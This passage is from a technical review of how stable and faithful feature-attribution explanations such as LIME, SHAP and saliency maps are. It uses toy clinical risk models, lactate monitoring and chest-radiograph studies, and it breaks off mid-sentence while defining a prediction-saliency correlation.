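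Most of the seven explanation methods tested were unstable. In one photograph of a dog, an almost invisible change moved the model's predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different. Methods that probe a model with altered inputs, such as LIME, tended to be less stable than those that use gradients.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer debugging the model wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that the model should have ignored. Someone who hopes to learn about the disease needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

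*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of the case. Unlike the Lipschitz ratio, it does not divide this change by the distance between the inputs. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, whereas the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit for gradient explanations of common neural networks.

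A poor score on either measure may come from the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and several other explainers have stronger guarantees of stability when the model is smoother. The explainer's settings also affect the score. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives an upper limit on the Lipschitz ratio for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Doubling the spread of the noise halves this limit, so an analyst could make explanations look more stable by increasing the noise, without improving the explanation for any patient.

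### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal and colleagues object that dividing by the input change assumes the model treats similar inputs alike. They propose three "relative stability" measures, which all have the form

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max(D,\; \epsilon_{\min})}$$

The numerator is the percentage change in each attribution, which allows comparisons between methods that work on different scales. The maximum runs over slightly altered copies of the case that keep the same predicted class. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero, and $D$ differs between the three measures:

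| Measure | $D$ | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | $\left\lVert (x - \tilde{x})/x \right\rVert$ | Percentage change in the inputs |
| Relative representation stability | $\left\lVert (\mathcal{L}_x - \mathcal{L}_{\tilde{x}})/\mathcal{L}_x \right\rVert$ | Percentage change in a hidden layer $\mathcal{L}$ of the network |
| Relative output stability | $\left\lVert h(x) - h(\tilde{x}) \right\rVert$ | Change in the model's raw score $h$, before it becomes a class |

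A higher value means a less stable explanation. The formulas don't work directly on the two-input model, because a percentage change is undefined when an attribution starts at zero, as it does for blood pressure in state (1, 0). A simplified output ratio divides the plain change in the explanation by the plain change in risk. From (1, 0) to (1, 1), it is 0.41 divided by 0.5, or 0.82. From (1, 0) to (0, 1), the explanation changes by 0.42 and the risk doesn't change, so the ratio has no finite value. A floor of 0.001 on the change in risk would make the ratio 424, and a floor of 0.0001 would make it 4,243. The explanation is correct, but it scores very poorly, and the size of the score depends on an arbitrary floor.

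The same thing happens with small steps and the full formula. In the earlier model with risk $1/(1 + e^{-k(u-v)})$, suppose a patient goes from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01). Both inputs and the sizes of both Integrated Gradients attributions rise by 1%, so relative input stability is exactly 1. The raw score stays at zero, and with a floor of 0.0001, relative output stability is 141.

The representation measure may handle such cases better. If a hidden layer represents saturation and blood pressure in separate units, the swap changes that layer's activations, so the ratio stays moderate. However, the measure requires access to the model's internals, and a layer close to the output may already have merged the two problems into one number.

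Keeping only copies with the same predicted class also causes a problem for monitoring. Suppose the hospital sounds an alarm at a risk of 0.5. The move from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the risk from 0.4 to 0.9, which changes the predicted class. The comparison therefore includes the swap that leaves the risk at 0.4 but excludes this move, when a doctor most needs the explanation to change.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on records about credit, bail and income, using 100 cases per dataset and 50 altered copies of each case. SmoothGrad was the most stable, by 12.7% on average. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in their image experiments but the least faithful, which suggests that some of its stability comes from blurring.

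Kiourti and colleagues were mainly concerned that stability scores mix the effects of the explainer with those of the model. They trained a good and a poor version of each image classifier. On one set of photographs, a sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good classifier and fourth for the poor one. Their own measure, which compares explanations only between inputs that the model scores similarly, ranked the methods in the same order for both versions. This is useful for comparing explainers, but it does not help with the swap between states (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two states have identical scores, so if they counted as neighbours, the whole difference of 0.42 would be measured as instability.

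Using percentage changes to adjust for scale also affects how methods compare. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), a new measure of noise in attributions had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz ratio, neither of which adjusts for scale. It agreed less well with relative input stability, which does.

### Comparing lists and rankings

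Clinicians usually see a short list of reasons, so many studies compare lists. The Jaccard index is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-five lists that share four inputs have an index of 4/6, or 0.67.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all $d$ inputs. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks them by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign, and calculates

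$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{d^3 - d}\,\big(g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_d^2\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the gap between the ranks of input $i$ in the two explanations. The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The paper also uses Kendall's $\tau$, which reacts more to local changes of order.

For the patient who goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the top input changes from saturation to blood pressure. Comparing only the top input before and after gives a Jaccard index of 0, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −1. These are the worst possible scores, even though the explanation is again correct. The opposite error occurs in the linear model whose two inputs doubled. The risk rose but the ranking stayed the same, so both measures give a perfect 1.

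Other measures keep some of the information that ranks discard. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks on networked devices, adds cosine similarity, which reflects the signs of attributions, and a normalised total change, which reflects their size. If every attribution doubles, cosine similarity stays at 1 but the total change increases. The study altered each numerical input by about 1% of its typical spread and kept only the copies with the same predicted class and similar confidence. This is a sensible way to test the effect of noise, but it cannot test responsiveness because it excludes every pair in which the prediction changed.

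A rank correlation between a patient's explanations at two times also needs a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an earlier study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A patient's explanation could therefore change more when a hospital switches to software with a different attribution method than when the patient's condition changes. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reasonably concludes that a claim of stability holds only for the attribution method tested.

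### A constant explanation gets a perfect score

Suppose a display always attributed 0.3 to saturation and 0.1 to blood pressure, whatever the patient's condition. Every stability measure so far would prefer it to the correct explanation:

| Measure | Correct, (1, 0) to (0, 1) | Correct, (1, 0) to (1, 1) | Constant | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input ratio | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified output ratio, with a floor | Depends on the floor | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
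| Jaccard index, top input only | 0 | 0 or 1, because of a tie | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | −1 | Undefined, because of a tie | 1 | 1 |

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that is the same for every input always gets the best possible max-sensitivity score, so nobody should minimise that score on its own.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, show the same thing in an experiment. Their score for data that arrive over time is close to what a monitoring system would need:

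$$\text{ERI-T} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{d}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between one explanation and the next. The constant explainer scored 1.0, but its top-ranked features were useless for predicting the outcome with a simple model. An explainer that multiplies each input by its gradient scored only 0.21, and its top features accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that a reliability score needs a test of usefulness beside it.

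When a patient in the two-input model deteriorates from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the explanation moves by 0.3 and then 0.41, for a score of 0.74. A patient who stays at (1, 0) scores 1. Sengupta and colleagues accept that explanations should change abruptly when the underlying signal does, but their formula has no term for this, so the explainer scores as less reliable for the patient who got worse. In their published results, random attributions also drift less over time than SHAP or Integrated Gradients on all three datasets compared. However, the same table includes a negative drift, which is impossible for a distance, so its figures may be unreliable.

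### Adding a test of faithfulness

A constant explanation fails as soon as someone checks it against the model. Yeh and colleagues do this with a measure called infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a substantial change to the input, such as a return to the baseline. The first term is the change in the model's output that the attributions imply, and the second is the actual change. The measure averages the squared difference between them over many such input changes. In state (0, 1), returning blood pressure to normal lowers the risk by 0.3. The correct attribution implies 0.3, so its squared error is zero, while the constant display implies 0.1, so its squared error is 0.04. Shapley values can also have nonzero error. In state (1, 1), restoring saturation alone lowers the risk by 0.5, but its attribution is 0.4 because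 the Shapley rule splits the interaction between the two inputs.

Explanations with low infidelity appear to help people identify what a model relies on. Yeh and colleagues trained image classifiers that relied on either a picture or its caption, and asked 16 people to use the explanations to tell which one each classifier relied on. The participants were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity and about half the time with the others.

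Explanations can become more stable and more faithful at the same time. When Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to gradient maps of handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They attribute this to modest smoothing, but their proof requires conditions that not every model meets. Kiourti and colleagues reported a less favourable result for SmoothGrad, but they used a different measure of faithfulness, a correlation, so both findings may hold.

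Another approach tests directly whether attributions match the model's responses. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) changes the two inputs with the largest attributions and checks whether the output shifts in the same proportion. It also checks whether changing inputs with attributions near zero makes little difference. Blood pressure in state (1, 0) fails the second check because it has zero attribution but changing it changes the model's output. Other researchers, including some who work with chest radiographs, measure responsiveness by correlating the change in the prediction with the change in the explanation.

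*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) combines stability and faithfulness in one Trust Score. The models predict four levels of chronic malnutrition using 83 features, such as rainfall, rice production and market prices. The data are 253 records from the 23 regions of Madagascar. The researchers audited SHAP and LIME on 30 test records, adding random noise to each record ten times.

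Half of the score is robustness. The researchers rescale each explanation into shares that sum to 1, then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much two explanations differ. The divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two sets. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. Robustness is 1 minus the average divergence. The correct explanations for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have a robustness of 0.

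The other half is fidelity. The researchers replace the $k$ features with the highest attributions by their average values and calculate

$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered record. They describe a value near 1 as a sign that the top features matter to the model. The formula gives the opposite result, because it is near 1 when replacing those features hardly moves the prediction. In state (1, 0), an explanation that correctly puts saturation first gets 1 − 0.3/0.4, or 0.25, if the replacement is the normal value. One that wrongly puts blood pressure first gets a perfect 1. The published values fall as the researchers replace more features, which fits the formula and not the description. LIME's fidelity of 0.984 for three features of a neural network therefore means that those features barely mattered. By this formula,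 a constant explanation that always named irrelevant features would get full marks on both halves, so the Trust Scores, which run from 0.640 to 0.871, are no basis for choosing an explainer.

The study's more useful observation is that SHAP sometimes returned zero for every feature when the XGBoost model was nearly certain. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees. This model and the other two original models all had an AUC above 0.99, where AUC measures how well a model ranks cases and 1 is perfect. To make the divergence computable, the researchers added a tiny constant to every value, which turns an all-zero explanation into equal shares, so any two such explanations look identical. XGBoost with SHAP had the highest robustness in the study, 0.978, and the empty explanations can only have raised that score.

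Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the zeros to mean that no feature matters because the model is already confident in its prediction. This is doubtful because SHAP values satisfy completeness, so they can all be zero only if the prediction equals the average prediction. A fault in the software or the set-up is at least as likely. They also found that XGBoost's fidelity stayed at 0.620 whether they replaced three features or 82, which they attribute to overconfidence. Fidelity would also stay constant if the top three features accounted for the whole effect.

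### When LIME looks more stable than SHAP

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared explainers on 32 datasets. They measured sensitivity by making 20 slightly altered copies of each case and averaging the change in its explanation. For models with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 90 to 95 out of 100, and cases that every model classified correctly, average sensitivity was 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of input combinations. By this measure, LIME was more than seven times as stable.

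LIME was also less faithful than Kernel SHAP in that group, averaging 0.13 compared with 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. For models with slightly lower F1 scores, LIME's faithfulness was −0.08. Pereira and colleagues conclude that LIME was the most stable of their methods but was not reliable with the settings they used.

Those settings may account for much of the gap. LIME counted only altered copies very close to the case, and it used a type of regression that shrinks feature weights towards zero. With 93 features in the average dataset, few of its 200 random copies would have been that close, so it may have returned small, similar weights for every case. That would be a mild form of the constant explanation, although Pereira and colleagues did not test for it. Kernel SHAP also had only 200 samples, so part of its apparent sensitivity could come from differences between repeated runs on the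 same case. The exact figures are also uncertain, because in the group with the highest F1 scores, LIME's average sensitivity (0.374) exceeds its maximum (0.344), which could not happen if both came from the same altered copies.

An earlier comparison, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), found the reverse. It used logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to supply a reference explanation. SHAP was the most stable method by the local Lipschitz ratio and LIME the least, but LIME's explanations were the most accurate. So in both studies, whichever of LIME and SHAP was less stable was more faithful. This is not a general rule, because Yeh and colleagues improved stability and faithfulness together. But the two studies do show that a low sensitivity score alone is not a reason to trust LIME or SHAP to explain a patient's changing risk.

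### Whether the prediction survives added features

Some papers use "stability" for a different property. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, treat an explanation as a selection of inputs and ask whether the prediction stays the same when they add a few more. In one of their examples, LIME selects parts of a photograph that are enough for a model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but the model predicts a coral reef when three more parts are added.

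An explanation is "hard stable" at radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ inputs changes the prediction. "Soft stability" measures how often the prediction survives:

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ marks the selected inputs, $x \odot \alpha$ is the case with all other inputs masked, and $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every selection that adds at most $r$ inputs to $\alpha$. The sign $\cong$ means that the model predicts the same class. Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by testing random additions. With about 185 additions, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, however many inputs the model has.

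This measure handles the swap correctly. Suppose the alarm sounds at a risk of 30% and a masked input counts as normal. The explanation selects saturation in state (1, 0) and blood pressure in state (0, 1). Adding the other input leaves the alarm on in both states, so both explanations get a rate of 1. A constant explanation that selected saturation in state (0, 1) would get 0.5, because the alarm is off with saturation alone and comes on when blood pressure is added.

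Soft stability does not compare explanations between two patient states, so it cannot show how an explanation changes when the patient's condition changes. An explanation that selects every input gets a stability rate of 1 because no inputs are left to add, so the rate means little unless the explanation selects few inputs.

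## Telling a change in the patient from noise in the explanation

A difference between two explanations means little without knowing how much the explanation of a single unchanged case varies between runs. Suppose a monitoring display gives lactate an attribution of 0.12, and an hour later it gives 0.15. A doctor who concludes that lactate has become a bigger problem could be wrong, because a second run of the explanation software on the first set of measurements might also have returned 0.15. Stability scores don't isolate this variation, because they compare explanations of different inputs and so mix the effect of the input with random variation between runs.

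### One rise in lactate

Suppose repeated runs on the same measurements have a standard deviation of 0.03, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Both the earlier and the later attribution contain such an error, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.042$$

The rise of 0.03 is smaller than that. If nothing had changed, two single runs would still differ by at least 0.03 about 48% of the time. If lactate's contribution really had risen by 0.03, the second run would still be lower than the first 24% of the time. Single runs therefore cannot separate the two values. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the runs would have to differ by about 0.083.

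Averaging helps because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. With 50 runs at each hour, each average has a standard error of about 0.004, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.006. The rise is five times that standard error, and chance alone would produce it less than once in a million comparisons. Five runs at each hour would not be enough, because the averages would have to differ by 0.037 to be distinguishable from noise. Several studies use five runs, including one of Australian hospital models. About 16 runs at each hour would detect a true rise of 0.03 four times out of five.

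These figures apply to a single planned comparison. A display that tested 22 laboratory values every hour at the 5% level would flag about 26 changes a day in a patient whose measurements never changed. A hospital would need a stricter threshold, and therefore more runs, to keep false alarms rare.

### Random sampling inside the explainer

LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random samples, and a language model that summarizes the attributions in writing can add more variation.

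To measure the explainer's share, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets, which cover diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customers who leave a company. They compared LIME, SHAP, a random control and DiCE, a method that looks for altered cases with a different prediction. For every input they estimated the distribution of its attributions over the 50 runs. They then measured how far the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two inputs were apart:

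$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked inputs whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues chose 0.9, so they count a ranking as reliable only for the top inputs that rarely change places.

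SHAP did best. With random forest models, its attributions on the diabetes and customer data were practically identical in every run, which Conti and colleagues explain by the large number of samples. On the heart disease data, SHAP's ranking was reliable at least as far down as LIME's in 74% of cases. The reverse was true in 36%, and both figures include ties. On the phone data, DiCE did no better than the random control in 82% of cases.

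The measure compares two inputs in one patient, but it works equally well for one input at two times. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the two averages are $\Delta$ apart, the distance becomes

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For lactate, $z$ is 0.5 and $d$ is about 0.55, well short of 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would take a rise of about 0.08, close to the 0.083 from the significance calculation. Extra runs give a better estimate of the overlap but do not reduce it. The doctor benefits from 50 runs only if the display shows their average, because the distributions of two such averages are almost completely separate.

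Conti and colleagues point out that a constant explanation can get a perfect score on this measure too, and that a faithful explanation can score badly when two inputs matter almost equally.

### The choice of background data

SHAP fills in the inputs it has not yet included with values from a set of background cases. Many users draw this set at random, so a new draw changes the explanation even if the software tries every combination of inputs.

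In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "explanation multiplicity" to mean that the same method gives several different explanations of the same case. They tested five types of model on four datasets about credit, income and diabetes. They held the trained model fixed, explained each case five times with a fresh draw of 100 background cases (a common size in SHAP's official tutorials), and compared all ten pairs of explanations.

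With one type of neural network, the three top-ranked features differed in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The highest figure was for the loan default data, where even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons. The top feature differed much less often on the diabetes data and the smaller credit dataset, in about 6% and 4% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control which combinations of features the software sampled. On three of the four datasets, however, the sampling limit was high enough for the software to try every combination, so the background was probably the main source of the differences.

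The numerical changes were small, and the distance between two explanations almost never exceeded a reference level that the researchers calculated from randomly generated attributions. But several features had similar attributions, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The explanations would have seemed stable if measured only by the average size of the changes, although a user reading a top-three list would often have seen different reasons.

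A model gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Over five runs, the attribution of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 and its rank from second to eleventh. No feature reached the top three in more than three runs. This was an unusually bad case, since the median applicant in that dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs. On the loan-default data, explanations of confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) sometimes varied more than those of predictions near 50%.

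Intensive-care data give a more direct check on the lactate example. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Yuan, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions in Boston. They explained its predictions for 13,476 patients, redrawing the background patients 100 times at each of several sample sizes. The variance of lactate's attribution, summed over all the patients explained, was 22.63 with 100 background patients and 3.05 with 1,000. Dividing by the number of patients explained and taking the square root gives typical standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.015.

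The assumed 0.03 is therefore realistic. Even with 1,000 background patients, two single runs would differ by 0.03 or more about 16% of the time if the patient had not changed. The noise also depends heavily on the input. For systolic blood pressure, the same calculation gives 0.14 with 100 background patients and 0.04 with 1,000, so a threshold suited to lactate would produce many false alarms for blood pressure. Yuan and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions, so these figures may be too low but not too high.

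On the loan-default data, Hwang and colleagues cut disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19% by using 1,600 background cases instead of 100, but computing time grows in proportion to the size of the background. Explaining 9,000 cases once with the smaller background took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per case. Fifty runs for one case would take eight minutes at that speed, too long for a monitor that updates every five minutes unless the hospital used more hardware or a faster explainer.

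An option that needs less computation is to replace the background with the centres of clusters of similar cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this removed most of the variation between runs but also changed the explanation. For a decision tree on the loan-default data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly drawn cases. The clusters define a different baseline, so the explanation describes a slightly different comparison.

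Attributions depend on the mix of patients in the background as well as their number. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compares MIMIC-III backgrounds in which 8.8% of patients died, the actual rate, with ones in which 50% did. Suppose a model's average prediction matches those rates and a patient has a predicted risk of 40%. By completeness, the attributions must add up to about +31 percentage points with the first background and −10 with the second. Averaging over many draws would not remove this difference, because it comes from the choice of mix.

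For monitoring, the simplest remedy is to use the same large background sample at both hours. Much of the sampling error is then the same in both attributions and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The hospital should still repeat the comparison with a few other background samples, because fixing the random seed hides how much the rise in attribution depends on the sample drawn.

### Retraining the model

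Averaging runs removes only the explainer's randomness. The attribution from one run has three parts:

$$\phi = \mu + m + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average attribution over all the models the hospital might have trained on such data, $m$ is the difference between the attribution of the model it did train and that average, and $e$ is the error of this particular run. Averaging fifty runs reduces $e$ to about a seventh of its size but does not change $m$.

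If the same model scores the patient at both hours, $m$ is likely to be similar each time and partly cancels. The rise from 0.12 to 0.15 is then a fact about this model, although another equally accurate model might not show it. If the hospital retrains the model between the two hours, $m$ changes too. Suppose that it has a standard deviation of 0.05, an invented figure. The difference between two averages of 50 runs then has a standard deviation of

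$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.05^2 + \frac{2 \times 0.03^2}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

The rise of 0.03 is again well within the noise, and no number of further runs would change that.

Retraining can alter explanations even when accuracy stays the same. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, in the order of the training data, or in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On a dataset of spoken letters, every pool had an average accuracy of about 86%. The researchers compared the top-ranked features of networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class for the same case. They used four attribution methods that involve no random sampling, including Integrated Gradients, so any differences in the explanations came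 from the networks. Networks of similar accuracy could highlight different features, and on the tabular datasets different initial weights generally led to the least overlap. On images, the overlap varied less between the three sources of randomness.

Explanations can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that even when models of different types make the same predictions, their explanations can differ on which features mattered.

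Whether a hospital should worry more about the model or the explainer seems to depend on how much data it has. Hwang and colleagues varied each in turn. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement on their two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, while varying the explainer caused more on the two with about 45,000. Many hospital models are built on datasets closer in size to the small ones, such as the transplant model from Düsseldorf, which used data from 891 patients.

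Retraining a clinical risk model can shift the predictions themselves. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) retrained neural networks on random resamples of the original patients. In data on 4,434 people from the Framingham study of heart disease, an ordinary network's predictions differed from the median of the retrained networks' predictions by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Because of completeness, shifts like these usually change the attributions too.

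Matijevic and Yau reduced the gap to 5.7 points, with no substantial loss of accuracy, by penalising a network during training when it differed from the retrained ones. SHAP ranked the features of the ordinary and penalised networks similarly, with a correlation of 0.965. This suggests that the penalty did not change what the network relied on, but it does not show that the explanation for an individual patient would stay the same if the network were retrained.

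Genetic data are a harder test, because thousands of inputs overlap in the information they carry. Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, predicted survival in 15 types of cancer from the activity of 2,000 genes, using 6,248 patient samples. For each cancer they trained 50 networks on different parts of the data, applied six explanation methods and listed the 100 most important genes for each network. They measured agreement between lists with the Kuncheva index, which corrects for chance:

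$$K = \frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

where $r$ is the number of genes on both lists, $k$ the length of each list and $n$ the total number of genes. Two random lists of 100 would share five genes on average and have an index of 0.

Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene's values across patients and records how much accuracy drops, had a median index of about 0.02, or roughly seven shared genes out of 100. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, was the most stable method overall. In one group of brain tumours its median index was above 0.41, or about 44 shared genes, so more than half of each list changed from one network to the next. The networks differed in training data as well as random seed, and the lists describe whole models, not individual patients. The study therefore cannot be used to set $m$ for one patient's explanation, but it does give a reason not to treat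 a list from a single trained model as a finding about the disease.

Zuo and colleagues go further and propose stability as a sign of biological validity, because more stable explanations tended to contain more genes individually associated with survival. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network, was an exception in their results. It was far more stable than permutation importance but found fewer of those genes. Its median was 32% below DeepSHAP's, compared with 24% below for permutation importance.

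Averaging attributions over several trained models, as the Düsseldorf researchers did with five, reduces $m$. With methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the averaged attributions explain the models' average prediction, so they will not add up to the score on the screen if that score comes from only one of the models.

Statistical models can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation. *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy* does this for an automated investment system by recalculating Shapley values with 50 random seeds and fitting a mixed-effects model, which separates consistent differences between variables from the random variation that the seeds introduce. A hospital could treat the hour as the consistent effect and the training run and explainer run as random effects, then test whether the rise in lactate's attribution is large compared with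 the variation from both.

### Changing the attribution method

Averaging cannot make two attribution methods agree, because they calculate different things. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the choice of method can even determine which model appears to have more stable explanations.

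Researchers trained three image networks, DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They first trained only the final layer of each network and then fine-tuned the whole network, after which all three had an AUC above 0.99. For each image, they compared the heat maps from before and after fine-tuning by dividing the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in either. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages, so that a corrected mistake could not account for a changed map.

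Two variants of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, produced the heat maps. LayerCAM weights each location in a network's feature map by the gradient at that location, while Grad-CAM++ combines gradients from across the whole map.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

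InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both, so only the top two places change.

The reversal is also more fragile than it looks in the table. The averages give rare classes extra weight, and tuberculosis has 53% of the weight although it makes up 4% of the test images. Tuberculosis accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM. In the paper's separate statistical comparison, the lead is only 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible. The COVID-19 images are better evidence for their argument. On those images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's hardly differed (0.825 and 0.818). Someone who had seen only the LayerCAM maps would have had no reason to expect InceptionV3's overlap to be so much lower with Grad-CAM++.

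Some of the movement may also have been justified. Fine-tuning raised InceptionV3's F1 score from 0.767 to 0.965, so the network probably learned to use better evidence, even for images it had already classified correctly.

Elangovan and Ting compare a claim of stability to a claim of statistical significance, which is meaningless unless the researcher names the test. One of the three objections they answer is that a single well-chosen method is enough. They reply that there are no agreed criteria for matching methods to networks, and that InceptionV3 would have passed with one method and done much worse with the other.

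Elangovan and Ting argue that unstable explanations matter even when predictions are accurate, because clinicians and regulators also expect trustworthy explanations. In their experiment, the maps changed even when the diagnosis was right both times. But the Australian intensive-care staff who were interviewed were not much troubled by conflicting reasons for a correct alert, which gives the view that such instability is harmless more support than Elangovan and Ting allow.

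The remaining objection is that different methods measure different things, so disagreement is normal and can be informative. Elangovan and Ting partly accept this but say that it supports their case, because a result from one method then cannot establish stability in general. They are right, but a hospital that wants to know whether lactate's attribution has risen only needs to name its method and use the same one at both hours. It doesn't need a second method to agree. Elangovan and Ting want regulators to require manufacturers to specify the attribution method and to revalidate the device if they change it.

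## Chest radiographs: testing whether heat maps follow the prediction

Doctors at a hospital that has settled on one attribution method still need to know whether the explanations change when the model's prediction changes. Researchers have tested this most directly on chest radiographs. A network estimates the probability of a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and a saliency map marks the areas that contributed to the estimate.

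Earlier work on radiographs tested the maps in other ways. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, examined eight saliency methods on images of pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around the lung). They checked whether the maps covered the abnormality, whether separately trained networks produced similar maps, and whether the maps changed when random numbers replaced the network's trained weights. Every method failed at least one test. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, located abnormalities best and gave the most similar maps after retraining. But its maps also stayed fairly similar when the network had random weights, so some of that similarity may have come from the radiograph rather than from what the network had learned. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based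 Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, found that no method met all four of their criteria on bone and joint images.

Arun and colleagues kept each radiograph the same and changed the network, so their results can't show what happens to a heat map when the image and the prediction change.

### Prediction–saliency correlation

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested whether heat maps follow the prediction. They define "dynamic consistency" as two requirements. The map should change when a change in the image substantially alters the prediction, and it should stay the same when an irrelevant change leaves the prediction as it was. They call the first sensitivity and the second robustness, which correspond to responsiveness and stability. Dynamic consistency is close to the consistency criterion that Tonekaboni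 and colleagues drew from their interviews, but the paper also provides a way to measure it, the prediction–saliency correlation (PSC).

The researchers make an altered copy of each radiograph $i$, then measure how far the prediction $p_i$ and the map $m_i$ have moved:

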